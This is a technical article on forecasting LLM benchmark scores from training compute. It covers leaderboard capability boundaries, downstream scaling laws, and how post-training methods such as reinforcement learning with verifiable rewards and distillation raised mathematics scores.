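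On MATH Lvl 5, models with few parameters improved greatly, yet the boundary rose mainly at high compute. These findings are compatible because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as parameters, so a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 30 trillion tokens counts as a high-compute model in this data.

Both fitted values for MATH Lvl 5 lie at the ends of the date range, where a fitted curve is least reliable, so the 0.94 is rough.

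### The older leaderboard

Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used an earlier set of six tests. Two boundaries jumped between the first and second periods, those for GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic word problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). By the third period all six tests were saturated, meaning the best models could gain little more on them.

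The jump on GSM8K suggests that the boundary for mathematics was already moving before MATH Lvl 5 replaced GSM8K. Mathematics does not seem to be the only exception, because the boundary also moved on TruthfulQA, which contains no mathematics.

Old and new curves can also agree because a test is saturated. Once the best models score close to perfect, the boundary cannot rise much, even if post-training is improving quickly. This is not yet a serious concern for the four steady tests on the newer leaderboard, whose boundaries at 10^24 FLOP are all at or below 0.70. IFEval's boundary, at 0.83, has less room to rise.

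### How stable is "stable"?

In a summary for the ICML conference, Zhang and colleagues write that the boundaries "remain stable over time for most tasks". In the paper's appendix, they describe the coverage errors as around 1 to 2 per cent, which is a tight tolerance in only one direction.

The error can never exceed +0.02, which is also the error of a useless boundary fixed at a perfect score. GPQA reached this limit in the first pair, where no later model scored above the curve. This doesn't show that the old curve was accurate, or that the attainable score had not fallen. A curve that is too high is also a problem for developers, because it leads them to expect a score that the planned model will probably miss.

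Pinball loss rises only slightly when a curve is too high, so the rise is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between periods. Comparing the old curve with one fitted to the later models is more direct. Zhang and colleagues plot such pairs of curves, and a developer should look at the distance between them as well as at coverage.

The fitted curves are higher than intended, which can also hide small rises in scores. On the four steady tests, 99.8 per cent of the models used for fitting scored at or below the curve, rather than the intended 98 per cent. If scores at a given compute are normally distributed, the gap between the median curve and the boundary on these tests implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.05. Every score could then rise by about 0.04 before the share at or below the curve fell to 98 per cent.

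In the later periods, coverage on these four tests averaged 99.4 per cent. Under the same assumption, that fall corresponds to the boundary rising by about 0.015 in a quarter, though some of the fall would happen anyway when a curve is tested on models that weren't used to fit it. On MATH Lvl 5, where scores are more spread out, the same calculation gives a rise of about 0.07. These estimates are rough because they depend on the shape of the distribution's upper tail, and because no more than about 30 later models were above the curve on each of the four steady tests. They suggest that the boundaries on the steady tests moved much less than the one for mathematics, but may still have moved.

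A small quarterly rise matters because the rolling test uses a new curve each time. A boundary that rose by 0.015 every quarter could pass all three checks and still be 0.06 higher after a year. Someone planning a large training run will often need the curve to last at least that long. Among Zhang and colleagues' results, only the comparison with post-closure models covers that long a period, and the old curves mostly held in that comparison.

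The checks also reuse the same base models. Llama 3 8B had 167 descendants in the first period and then 113, 156 and 197 in the next three. Some later entries are built on much older models, including 13 descendants of Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, that arrived in early 2025. When another batch of such models stays below the curve, this is good evidence that ordinary post-training of a familiar base has not improved much, but weak evidence about a base model with better pre-training data or a new architecture. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that a new class of recipe could raise the boundary at the same compute, which would show up as under-coverage in the next check.

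Shared base models also make the result for mathematics less certain than the number of models suggests. According to the reanalysis, if every model were an independent draw, the chance of seeing 4.8 per cent or more above a correct curve would be about 2 in 10^18. That figure is far too small because models that share a base are not independent. If the later models carried only as much information as 200 independent ones, about 4 of the 200 would be expected above a correct curve. The observed 4.8 per cent would be about 10 of the 200, and the chance of 10 or more would be a little under 1 per cent.

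The MATH result would hold after correcting for shared base models, and under-coverage in all three pairs makes chance an even less likely explanation. The IFEval result would not hold, because its overall share of 2.6 per cent has a probability of about 3 per cent even if all the models are independent. The correction therefore leaves little evidence of a lasting shift on IFEval, as opposed to a sharp change in the summer of 2024.

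## Why do predictions from compute hold within one recipe and fail across recipes?

The MATH boundary rose among models with the same pre-training compute, so compute alone could not have predicted the rise. Compute predicts scores much better when a developer keeps the recipe (the data, architecture and training method) fixed and only scales up. A new recipe can change how scores rise with compute, and results from the old recipe don't show what the new relationship will be.

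### Scaling up a fixed recipe

At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, carried out 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They used one mixture of web text, code and mathematics. For runs with 20 training tokens per parameter, they fitted a simple law to the accuracy Q on each of twelve tests:

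−log Q = A / C^α

C is training compute, and each test has its own A and α. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled Q so that guessing scores 0. Under this law, every tenfold increase in compute divides −log Q by the same factor. If that factor is 2 and a model scores 0.25, models with 10, 100 and 1,000 times the compute score 0.50, 0.71 and 0.84. The curve is S-shaped, like Zhang and colleagues' sigmoid, but its ceiling is always a perfect score.

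Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. By benchmark, it ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). These were all base models, and the largest took about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the 10^24 FLOP in the table of the six tests.

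Krajewski and colleagues then repeated the exercise with C4, a collection of web text, in place of the mixture. Scores on the mathematics and code tests stayed at chance level, while scores on eight other tests rose well above chance and followed a law of the same form with newly fitted coefficients. A developer who had used the original mixture's GSM8K curve to plan a model trained on C4 would have been badly wrong, even with the right compute figure. They therefore describe their laws as conditional on the data mixture, and warn that instruction tuning and preference training could change these laws.

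The fits also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. On a hard test, this cutoff could exclude every trial model a developer can afford to train.

For such tests, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the questions easier by degrees. In one version, the model sees the opening part of a worked solution. In another, it sees the whole solution with some words hidden. A third version combines the model's preferences for the next token with those of a stronger model that has the solution in front of it. The hint level H sets how much help the model gets, and H = 0 is the original test. With z for the base-10 logarithm of compute, they fitted all hint levels together:

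score = max(F, b + (a − b) × σ(βz + γH + δ))

F is the score of models too weak to show any trend, and a and b are the upper and lower levels of the S-curve. Because z and H are added inside the same sigmoid, hints act like extra compute, and one unit of H has the same effect as γ/β tenfold increases in compute. Small models that fail the original questions can therefore still help estimate how steeply the curve rises, and setting H = 0 gives the forecast for the original test.

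One test of the hinted law used Delphi, a series of openly released base models that differ in scale but share a recipe. Below 10^22 FLOP, these models solved at most 2 per cent of GSM8K problems without hints. The hinted law, fitted to models with at most 10^20 FLOP, predicted the score of a model with a thousand times more compute to within 3 points of the true 25.9 per cent. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low. Across Delphi and several families of post-trained models, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

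Even within one recipe, some of the error was due to chance. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained most Delphi sizes three times, each from a different random starting point. The forecasts that used the stronger model were off by an average of 3.3 points with these repeats and 10.2 points without them.

### Why many such laws fail

Other researchers have found far less regularity. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier scaling study by Gadre and colleagues. Only 18, or 39 per cent, showed smooth, predictable improvement. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to extrapolate.

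The studies disagree partly because they define "predictable" differently. Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight-line relationship between the score and a simple transformation of loss, and counted a sudden, sigmoid-like rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate. Krajewski and colleagues chose a law that can describe an S-shape and excluded models that scored near chance. The 39 per cent is therefore the share of tests that showed the straight-line relationship, and other compute-based curves might fit more tests. The small errors at Apple on twelve tests don't show that a test picked at random would be as predictable.

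Lourie and colleagues also give reasons for failure that a better formula would not remove. One is the choice of text for measuring loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, one training dataset looked better than another when they measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on program code. Predicting scores directly from compute avoids this problem, but not the others. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another that used some of the same training data. The two studies differed in model architecture, the number of answer choices, and other details. On BoolQ, a test made up of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models had losses that were too similar.

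Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, fitted S-shaped curves that predict score from loss for 66 tests, using models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. When they applied the curves to model families with different data, sizes and architectures, the error was about four times as large as on repeat runs of a familiar recipe. They used each new model's true loss, so all of the error came from predicting score from loss.

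Their comparison changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points to the data. It cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same pre-training data and loss have matching capabilities, even if their size, architecture or tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) differs. This fits the C4 result, where changing only the data removed all measurable ability in mathematics.

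A forecaster can reduce the error by using early results from the new recipe. Hu and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict scores from the probabilities a model gave to individual tokens and its scores in the first fifth of training. The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the S-shaped curves. A developer who has only a compute budget can't use this method, because it requires those early results.

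### Predicting across model families

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to combine models from different recipes in one law. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight common tests. The scores were closely related. Three combinations of them accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation between models, and the first, which is roughly a general average, for nearly 80 per cent by itself. Ruan and colleagues treat these combinations as a few underlying abilities that all models share to different degrees. For a single ability S, their law has two parts:

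S = θ × log C + ν

logit(score) = β × S + α

The logit is the inverse of the sigmoid σ, so the second line is an S-shaped curve in S. The numbers θ and ν are specific to a model family, such as Llama 2, and describe how efficiently it turns compute into ability. The numbers β and α are specific to the test and are the same for every family. Models from different families can therefore score differently at the same compute, but any two with equal abilities should score the same, whatever their recipes.

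To check the law, they fitted it to the 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and predicted the scores of the 30 larger ones. The tests included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, where abilities had appeared suddenly in earlier work. For two arithmetic tests, they lowered the limit to a quarter of Llama 2 7B's compute, because too many of the smaller models already had nearly perfect scores. Predictions from abilities were accurate, but predictions from compute alone were much worse.

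They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024, and the formulas held for 20 models released between then and September, including Llama 3.1 405B. This is stronger evidence than the first check because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that did not yet exist, but it covers only about four months.

The law did not predict these scores from compute, though. Ruan and colleagues needed a new model's scores on the common tests to find its abilities, so someone had to train the model first. A developer planning a model with a new recipe doesn't know θ and ν, which change with the recipe. Even the shared part of the law can fail if the new recipe improves one test score more than the model's general abilities would suggest.

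Zhang and colleagues did a similar analysis of the leaderboard scores. Three combinations again explained most of the variation, about 95 per cent, but the boundary rose clearly with compute only for the first and was almost flat for the other two. Pre-training compute can therefore be used to predict a good deal about how strong a model can be overall, but little about whether it will be unusually good at one kind of test.

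### Measuring a better recipe in units of compute

A 5-point gain on a knowledge test is hard to compare with a 5-point gain on a mathematics test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow under the old recipe to match the new recipe's score.

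On the example curve with a ceiling of 0.80, a model with 10^24 FLOP scores 0.54, and one with 5 × 10^24 scores 0.68. If a new recipe reaches 0.68 with 10^24 FLOP, its compute-equivalent gain is 5. Near the ceiling, a gain of about 5 raises the score only from 0.75 to 0.78.

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from various ways of improving a finished model, using other researchers' published results. Most of the gains were above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. Gains varied widely between tests, even for a single method. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model made with instruction tuning and preference training, the estimated gain was more than 3,900 on following instructions, but there was no gain on many other language tests. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text gave a gain of about 5 on science and engineering tests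 and more than 67 on mathematics.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues often had only a lower bound, from a case where an improved model beat a larger, unimproved one, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. The very large figures also partly reflect how little the old recipe gained from compute. When its curve is almost flat, the old recipe needs a huge increase in compute to match even a modest improvement in score.

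The estimates are from 2023, but the leaderboard allows a rough comparison with later practice. In the rolling test, the MATH boundary appeared to rise by about 0.07 in a typical quarter. If that boundary had the shape of the example curve, about doubling compute at 10^24 FLOP would produce the same rise.

### Three ways a curve can move

If a new recipe gives the same compute-equivalent gain at every level of compute, the whole curve shifts to the left. A new recipe can also raise the ceiling or make the curve steeper. The table applies each change to the example curve: a five-fold gain, a ceiling of 0.95 instead of 0.80, and a slope of 2.1 instead of 1.4 with the score at 10^22 FLOP held fixed.

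| Compute (FLOP) | Old curve | Left shift | Higher ceiling | Steeper curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 10^23 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 10^24 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 10^25 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The left shift helps most in the middle of the range and very little at the top, because the ceiling is still 0.80, so no left shift is enough to reach 0.85. With the higher ceiling, a model with 10^25 FLOP reaches 0.85, but its compute-equivalent gain is undefined because no amount of compute would have been enough under the old recipe.

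A ceiling below a perfect score can come from a fault that more compute doesn't fix. Suppose a recipe's models write a fifth of their correct answers in a form the marking program can't read. Then even a model that solves every problem scores 0.80, and a recipe that trains models to use the right format raises scores by a quarter at every level of compute.

The curve becomes steeper when a method helps larger models more. Davidson and colleagues note that this is typical of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In the table, the steeper curve has the same effect as multiplying compute by about 3 at 10^23 FLOP, 10 at 10^24 and 32 at 10^25. The gain measured on a small model would therefore be too low for a large one.

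The MATH Lvl 5 boundary rose mainly at high compute. This looks more like a higher ceiling or a steeper curve than a left shift, which would also have raised scores at much lower compute. The evidence isn't decisive, because even a left shift adds little to the score at the very bottom of an S-curve. At 10^21 FLOP, the five-fold gain in the example raises the score only from 0.04 to 0.08.

Telling a higher ceiling from a steeper curve is even harder. Both raise scores at high compute, and they differ clearly only where the old curve has begun to level off, a range in which the leaderboard has few models. The difference matters to a developer with a very large budget, because scores on the steeper curve soon stop rising, while a higher ceiling leaves room for further gains.

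### Where post-training has most to add

Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each official base model scored below the boundary at its own compute. Where they could, they measured how far the base model's best post-trained descendant scored above it.

Across the range of compute, both differences were largest on IFEval and MATH Lvl 5 and much smaller on MMLU-Pro, BBH, GPQA and MUSR. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, so the attainable score there depended mostly on pre-training, while much of it came from post-training on MATH Lvl 5 and IFEval.

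This suggests that new post-training methods can move a boundary most easily where base models score far below it. The six tests are consistent with this, since later models beat the boundaries on the two with large gaps but not on the four with small gaps.

Of those four tests, BBH and MUSR are the most informative because they test reasoning. If reasoning scores in general were improving while knowledge scores stayed flat, the boundaries for these two should have moved along with the one for MATH. They held, as we would expect from their small gaps. GPQA is less useful for telling the two explanations apart because its questions need both specialist knowledge and reasoning.

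However, six tests is a small sample. If two of the six boundaries moved at random, there would be a 1 in 15 chance that they were the two with the largest gaps. The measurements of gap and movement also overlap, because a base model's score is fixed at release and any later rise in the boundary widens the gap. A fairer test would measure the gap in the first period and the movement afterwards. The 2023 estimates help a little, because they showed unusually large gains for instruction following and mathematics before the second leaderboard opened.

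Base models may also score low on MATH and IFEval partly because they have had little practice writing free-text answers in the required form. A multiple-choice version of the same MATH problems would help separate the effect of format from a lack of mathematical ability. If base models came close to the boundary on that version, the format would explain much of the gap.

The boundary can also nearly stop moving while the gap between it and base models is still large. On IFEval, base models still score far below the boundary, but almost no models from early 2025 beat the curve fitted to the previous quarter. Once most developers know how to teach a skill, new recipes do little to widen the gap.

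A small gap also doesn't guarantee that a boundary will hold, because it only shows how much existing methods have added. Of the four steady tests, MUSR has the boundary that is least certain to hold. When Zhang and colleagues plotted MUSR scores against parameter count, larger post-trained models were clearly better than smaller ones, but larger base models were not. Post-training therefore seems to bring out an advantage of size that base scores don't show, and a better method could raise the boundary for large models first.

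## What changed in post-training to raise mathematics scores?

Models' mathematics scores are unusually easy to raise after pre-training. A program can check final answers, so nobody has to read millions of solutions. Developers can produce new problems in bulk by changing the numbers in old ones or by asking a model to write more. Longer answers also help because they let a model try a second method or catch a mistake.

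Most other skills lack at least one of these features. No program can reliably mark an essay. Factual answers are easy to mark, but writing out more steps rarely helps a model that never learned the fact. Among the leaderboard's other tests, IFEval is the most like mathematics, because a program can check whether a response contains a required keyword.

Developers have used these features in four ways: they train models on more mathematical text and worked solutions, apply reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers, train models to write out long reasoning, and distill strong reasoners into smaller models. The most informative experiments apply one of these practices to a single base model and compare its scores before and after, which keeps pre-training compute the same.

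### Mathematical text and synthetic solutions

The oldest of the four changes is training on more mathematics. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text improved performance as much as using more than 67 times the training compute. Developers later added synthetic solutions, which another model writes. Typically, a developer collects problems, has a strong model solve them, discards solutions with a wrong final answer, and trains the new model to predict the remaining solutions token by token.

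Large public collections of such solutions existed by 2024. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the list of post-training data for Olmo 3, an openly released model from the Allen Institute for AI. Four mathematics collections, all from 2024, supply about 270,000 of the 2.1 million examples (13 per cent) in the supervised stage and about 18 per cent of the 150,000 pairs in the preference stage.

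These counts show the practice was common but don't measure its effect, because the same training also taught chat and instruction following. To isolate the effect, a developer would have to repeat the training without the mathematics examples. The closest controlled result comes from pre-training, where Krajewski and colleagues found that models trained only on general web text stayed at chance level on mathematics.

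Mathematical text in pre-training also prepares a model for post-training. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of that name, the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, saw so much mathematics and code in pre-training that it can write plausible attempts, from which reinforcement learning can pick out the good ones. Some of the web pages in the pre-training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from stronger models before post-training began. DeepSeek says it did not add these answers deliberately.

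### Rewarding correct answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model earns a reward when an automatic check finds its answer correct. DeepSeek applied this directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no supervised examples first, and called the result R1-Zero. Each training step had four parts:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions.
2. A program checked each answer. For mathematics, it compared the final result, which had to be in a fixed form such as a box, with the known solution. For code, it ran tests. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that put the reasoning between the required markers.
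3. The program compared each answer's reward with the others for the same question.
4. An update made the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable, with limits on how far the model could change at once.

The comparison in the third part uses the formula

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is one answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct, a correct answer earns 1, and a wrong one earns 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update then pushes hardest towards the rare successes.

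If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model has no difference to learn from. A model that solves a given problem one time in ten has an 81 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, compared with less than 2 per cent for a model that solves it one time in a thousand. Stronger base models can therefore learn from harder problems, which may be one reason the MATH boundary rose mainly at high compute.

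R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. The competition has only 30 problems, so the choice of problems alone gives the final score a standard error of nearly 8 points, far less than the 62-point gain.

This gain took little extra compute, so it would barely move the model along the horizontal axis. DeepSeek-V3-Base uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The reinforcement learning produced about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length of 65,536 tokens, generating and training on them would have taken less than 5 per cent of the pre-training compute, by the same kind of estimate.

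The Allen Institute also used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that this stage improved scores at two model sizes. For a later 32-billion-parameter version, the training questions came from GSM8K, MATH and a set of prompts with checkable constraints. These questions train skills close to those that MATH Lvl 5 and IFEval measure, so some of the benefit may be specific to the tests.

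The benefit of reinforcement learning also depends on the training that came before it. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, one with only supervised training and one with preference training as well. The version with preference training scored higher, although the other nearly caught up on AIME 2025. The preference training had taught the model to favour answers from a 32-billion-parameter model over answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, and this alone gave strong gains in mathematics and code. Measuring only the reinforcement learning stage would therefore miss much of the improvement.

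### Training in long written reasoning

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although DeepSeek did not reward length. The model increasingly checked its work, tried alternatives and used the word "wait". At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the limit on answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The limit was the deliberate change at that point, so the jump is good evidence that longer reasoning contributed to the gain.

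A developer can also teach long reasoning by example. For the main R1 model, DeepSeek started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained it on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. That version scored 59.0 on AIME 2024, and reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0. Two further stages, which mixed reasoning with general tasks, brought the finished model to 79.8. That last gain is too small to interpret on a test of 30 problems.

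Part of the initial rise from 15.6 to 59.0 may reflect better presentation, because a base model can lose marks by failing to finish or to state its answer in the required form. A single score is not enough to determine whether such training adds ability or brings out what was already there.

Long reasoning also moves some of the compute from training to use. A model that writes 10,000 tokens per problem produces 20 times as many as one that writes 500. The capability boundary does not count this inference compute, so it can rise even when each answer costs much more to produce. A developer planning a cheap, fast model may therefore not get the higher scores at the old price per answer.

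The leaderboard may also have underrated models of this kind. Hugging Face showed each model four worked examples before a MATH Lvl 5 problem, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that such examples consistently made R1 perform worse.

### Distilling a strong reasoner into small models

Once one strong reasoning model exists, other developers can collect its written solutions and train smaller models on them. The smaller models then don't have to discover good methods by trial and error, which gives them nothing to learn from when all 16 attempts fail.

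DeepSeek released several such models, built on Qwen and Llama, with R1 in January 2025. It reports that they reasoned better than the original instruction-tuned versions. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that distillation gave a small model better results than applying the same reinforcement learning to it directly. The distilled models with 32 and 70 billion parameters also beat OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller commercial reasoning model, on coding and mathematics tasks.

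A larger teacher is not always a better one. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares teachers of three sizes:

| Test | 8B teacher | 14B teacher | 32B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 72.2 | 61.6 | 64.1 |
| Average of six mathematics tests | 33.2 | 29.4 | 29.0 |
| SciKnowEval, physics | 16.0 | 38.1 | 32.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 21.1 | 27.7 | 26.3 |

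The smallest teacher gave the best mathematics scores and the worst physics score. The GPQA Diamond results are weak evidence, since guessing earns 25 per cent. The mathematics results suggest that a small model's attainable score depends on both the teacher's strength and how well the teacher suits the model. A forecaster therefore can't predict the effect of distillation from the size of the best available teacher.

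### Which practices came early enough?

The release dates rule out open reasoning models as a simple explanation for the moving MATH boundary. OpenAI had a reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but kept it closed. R1 and its distilled versions appeared in January 2025, so open reasoning models could affect mainly the last of the leaderboard's four periods. The boundary had already moved by then. In July to September 2024, 7.0 per cent of new models scored above the old curve, more than in either later check.

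Better mathematical data and stronger base models are the more likely causes of that first rise. The rolling test can't separate their effects, because new base models often come with new data. Distilled reasoners may have contributed to the 5.1 per cent of models above the curve in early 2025. After that, all four practices were widely available. Olmo 3, one of the recent releases that Zhang and colleagues picked by hand, used several of them.

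The experiments on single base models used different tests or settings from the leaderboard's. They show that post-training can raise mathematics scores by tens of points at fixed pre-training compute, but not how much each practice moved the MATH Lvl 5 boundary.

### What the same training did to other tests

DeepSeek built several models on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which allows a comparison across subjects. V3 is its ordinary chat model, trained with supervised learning and reinforcement learning but without R1's long reasoning.

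| Test | Base model | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.6 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 87.1 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge, some reasoning) | 64.4 | 75.9 | 68.9 | 84.0 |
| SimpleQA (short questions of fact) | 20.1 | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

The gains can be specific to the skills that training rewards. R1-Zero's training raised its AIME score by 62 points but lowered its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, by 12, because the rewards covered mathematics, code and logic rather than general instructions. R1's later training stages restored instruction following but lowered the score on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, where R1 scored 78.8 and R1-Zero 88.1.

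The MMLU-Pro row shows R1 almost 20 points above its base model and 8 above V3, which seems to contradict the finding that this test's boundary held. The way the test was run probably explains the difference. DeepSeek's reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, which the leaderboard's multiple-choice format did not allow. A method that helps a model reason could therefore raise DeepSeek's figure by a lot and the leaderboard's by very little.

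This limits what a developer can conclude from the four steady boundaries, which describe how well models choose an answer without first working through the problem. A planned product that reasons at length may well score above the MMLU-Pro or GPQA boundary, even though these boundaries have barely moved.

### Why knowledge tests still reward size

A method for solving one kind of equation works on every equation of that kind, so a model can learn it from a modest number of examples. Facts don't generalize this way, since knowing the boiling point of one compound is little help with the next. A few million post-training examples can cover only a small part of the facts needed for a broad test. Most facts have to come from pre-training, and a larger model has more parameters to store them in.

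Reinforcement learning is a poor substitute, because it can only strengthen answers that the model already gives some of the time. R1-Zero's results on SimpleQA fit this account. It gained about 10 points, perhaps because reasoning helped it recall facts it half knew, but it still answered only 30 per cent of the questions correctly.

Zhang and colleagues measured the advantage of size with their fit by parameter count and date. For a test score q, it has the form

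logit(q) = α + βx + φ(t) + δg + θxg

Here x is the logarithm of the number of parameters, t is the release date, and φ(t) is a smooth trend over time. The switch g is 0 early in the data and 1 late. The effect of size is β at first and β + θ later, so size can become more or less important. They fitted this model to the leaderboard together with their newer evaluations, at the usual 98th percentile.

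| Estimate | MATH Lvl 5 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of size, early | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Effect of size, late | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Boundary at 13 billion parameters, early | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Boundary at 13 billion parameters, late | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models have nearly reached the top on mathematics, while larger ones keep their lead on knowledge. The coefficients show a greater late effect of size on MATH than on MMLU-Pro, but converting them to scores reconciles the two results. If x is a natural logarithm, going from 13 billion to 26 billion parameters would raise a model's score by only 2 points on MATH, to 0.96, but by 8 points on MMLU-Pro, to 0.60. Size adds little on MATH mainly because scores are already close to the maximum, so it could matter a great deal on a harder mathematics test.

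### Can 0.94 and 0.54 both be right?

The late boundary of 0.94 is hard to reconcile with the pooled compute boundary, which is 0.54 on the same test at 10^24 FLOP. A model with 13 billion parameters and 13 trillion training tokens uses almost exactly that much compute. Three differences between the two fits could explain the gap of 0.40.

Compute explains a small part of the rise in mathematics scores. Training a recent 13-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens instead of 13 trillion would raise its score on the earlier example curve only from 0.54 to 0.62.

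Newer data could explain much more of the gap. The pooled boundary uses leaderboard models up to March 2025, none of which scored above 0.71 on MATH Lvl 5, while the size-and-date model also uses evaluations up to March 2026. The rolling test suggested a rise of very roughly 0.07 a quarter, so four more quarters would add 0.28, about 70 per cent of the gap. However, Zhang and colleagues also fitted boundaries by size within the leaderboard's periods and found that the MATH curves tended to stabilise in the later ones. A steady rise is therefore an assumption. The jump to 0.94 must come mostly from models released after the leaderboard closed, or from the fit itself.

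The form of the fit is the weakest part of the analysis. The pooled curve can level off below a perfect score, but the size-and-date model cannot, so a strong time trend pushes its predictions towards 1. Recent data near 13 billion parameters is also sparse. The newer base models that Zhang and colleagues list by name have 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the only listed model with 13 billion is Llama 2, from 2023, so the late estimate for that size is largely an interpolation between smaller models and a few larger ones. The meaning of "late" is also uncertain, because the text defines g as marking a whole period, while the table's caption ties it to the first and last dates.

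So 0.94 is believable as a sign that the best recent models of this size far exceed the old boundary, but it is too fragile to use as a target for a planned model.

### Did small models really improve?

Zhang and colleagues also found that MATH Lvl 5 scores rose little at low compute. This doesn't conflict with the results for models with 13 billion parameters, because training on many trillions of tokens puts them in the middle or upper part of the compute range.

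This answer doesn't work for small models that also used little compute. With the late coefficient of 0.76 and again a natural logarithm, the size-and-date model implies a boundary of 0.69 for a model with 1 billion parameters, up from about 0.02 early on. Training such a model on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is still towards the lower end of the range. Apart from the suspicious outlier, no descendant of Llama 3.2 1B on the leaderboard scored above 0.08.

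Either the smallest models improved enormously after the leaderboard closed, or the formula is wrong for them. Distillation makes some improvement plausible. But the formula applies one time trend to all sizes and lets the effect of size change only by a constant amount. To give 0.94 at 13 billion parameters and 0.08 at 1 billion, the effect of size in the late period would have to be about 2.0, far above the fitted 0.76. The formula probably overstates the progress of very small models, since the direct comparison at low compute showed little rise. Testing more recent models with about 1 billion parameters would settle the matter and take little compute.

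### Is scale becoming a worse predictor?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues more broadly that scale predicts capability less and less. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) plots two years of entries on the first Open LLM Leaderboard. Over that period, a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best smaller model available at the time. Her examples include Llama 3 8B beating Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beating BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of its parameters.

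In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), Hooker credits much of recent progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as instruction tuning, distillation and written reasoning. She also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, while many abilities improve irregularly. If she is right, a capability boundary based on compute should keep going out of date.

When Zhang and colleagues repeated her plot on the second leaderboard, small models overtook many large ones on MATH Lvl 5, but this happened much less on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Results also varied by test on the first leaderboard, where by the third period extra compute brought little or no gain on any test except MMLU, the one most concerned with knowledge. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the other tests were too old or that their questions had leaked into training data.

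The plot also exaggerates how much the advantage of size has declined. It compares every large model with the single best small one, and the best small model's score rises as more people submit small models. It also places models by submission date, so ten descendants of Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, were compared with the best small models of early 2025. Such entries show that old large models can lose to new small ones, not that size has stopped helping among models of the same generation. In the size-and-date model, the effect of size grew over time on both tests.

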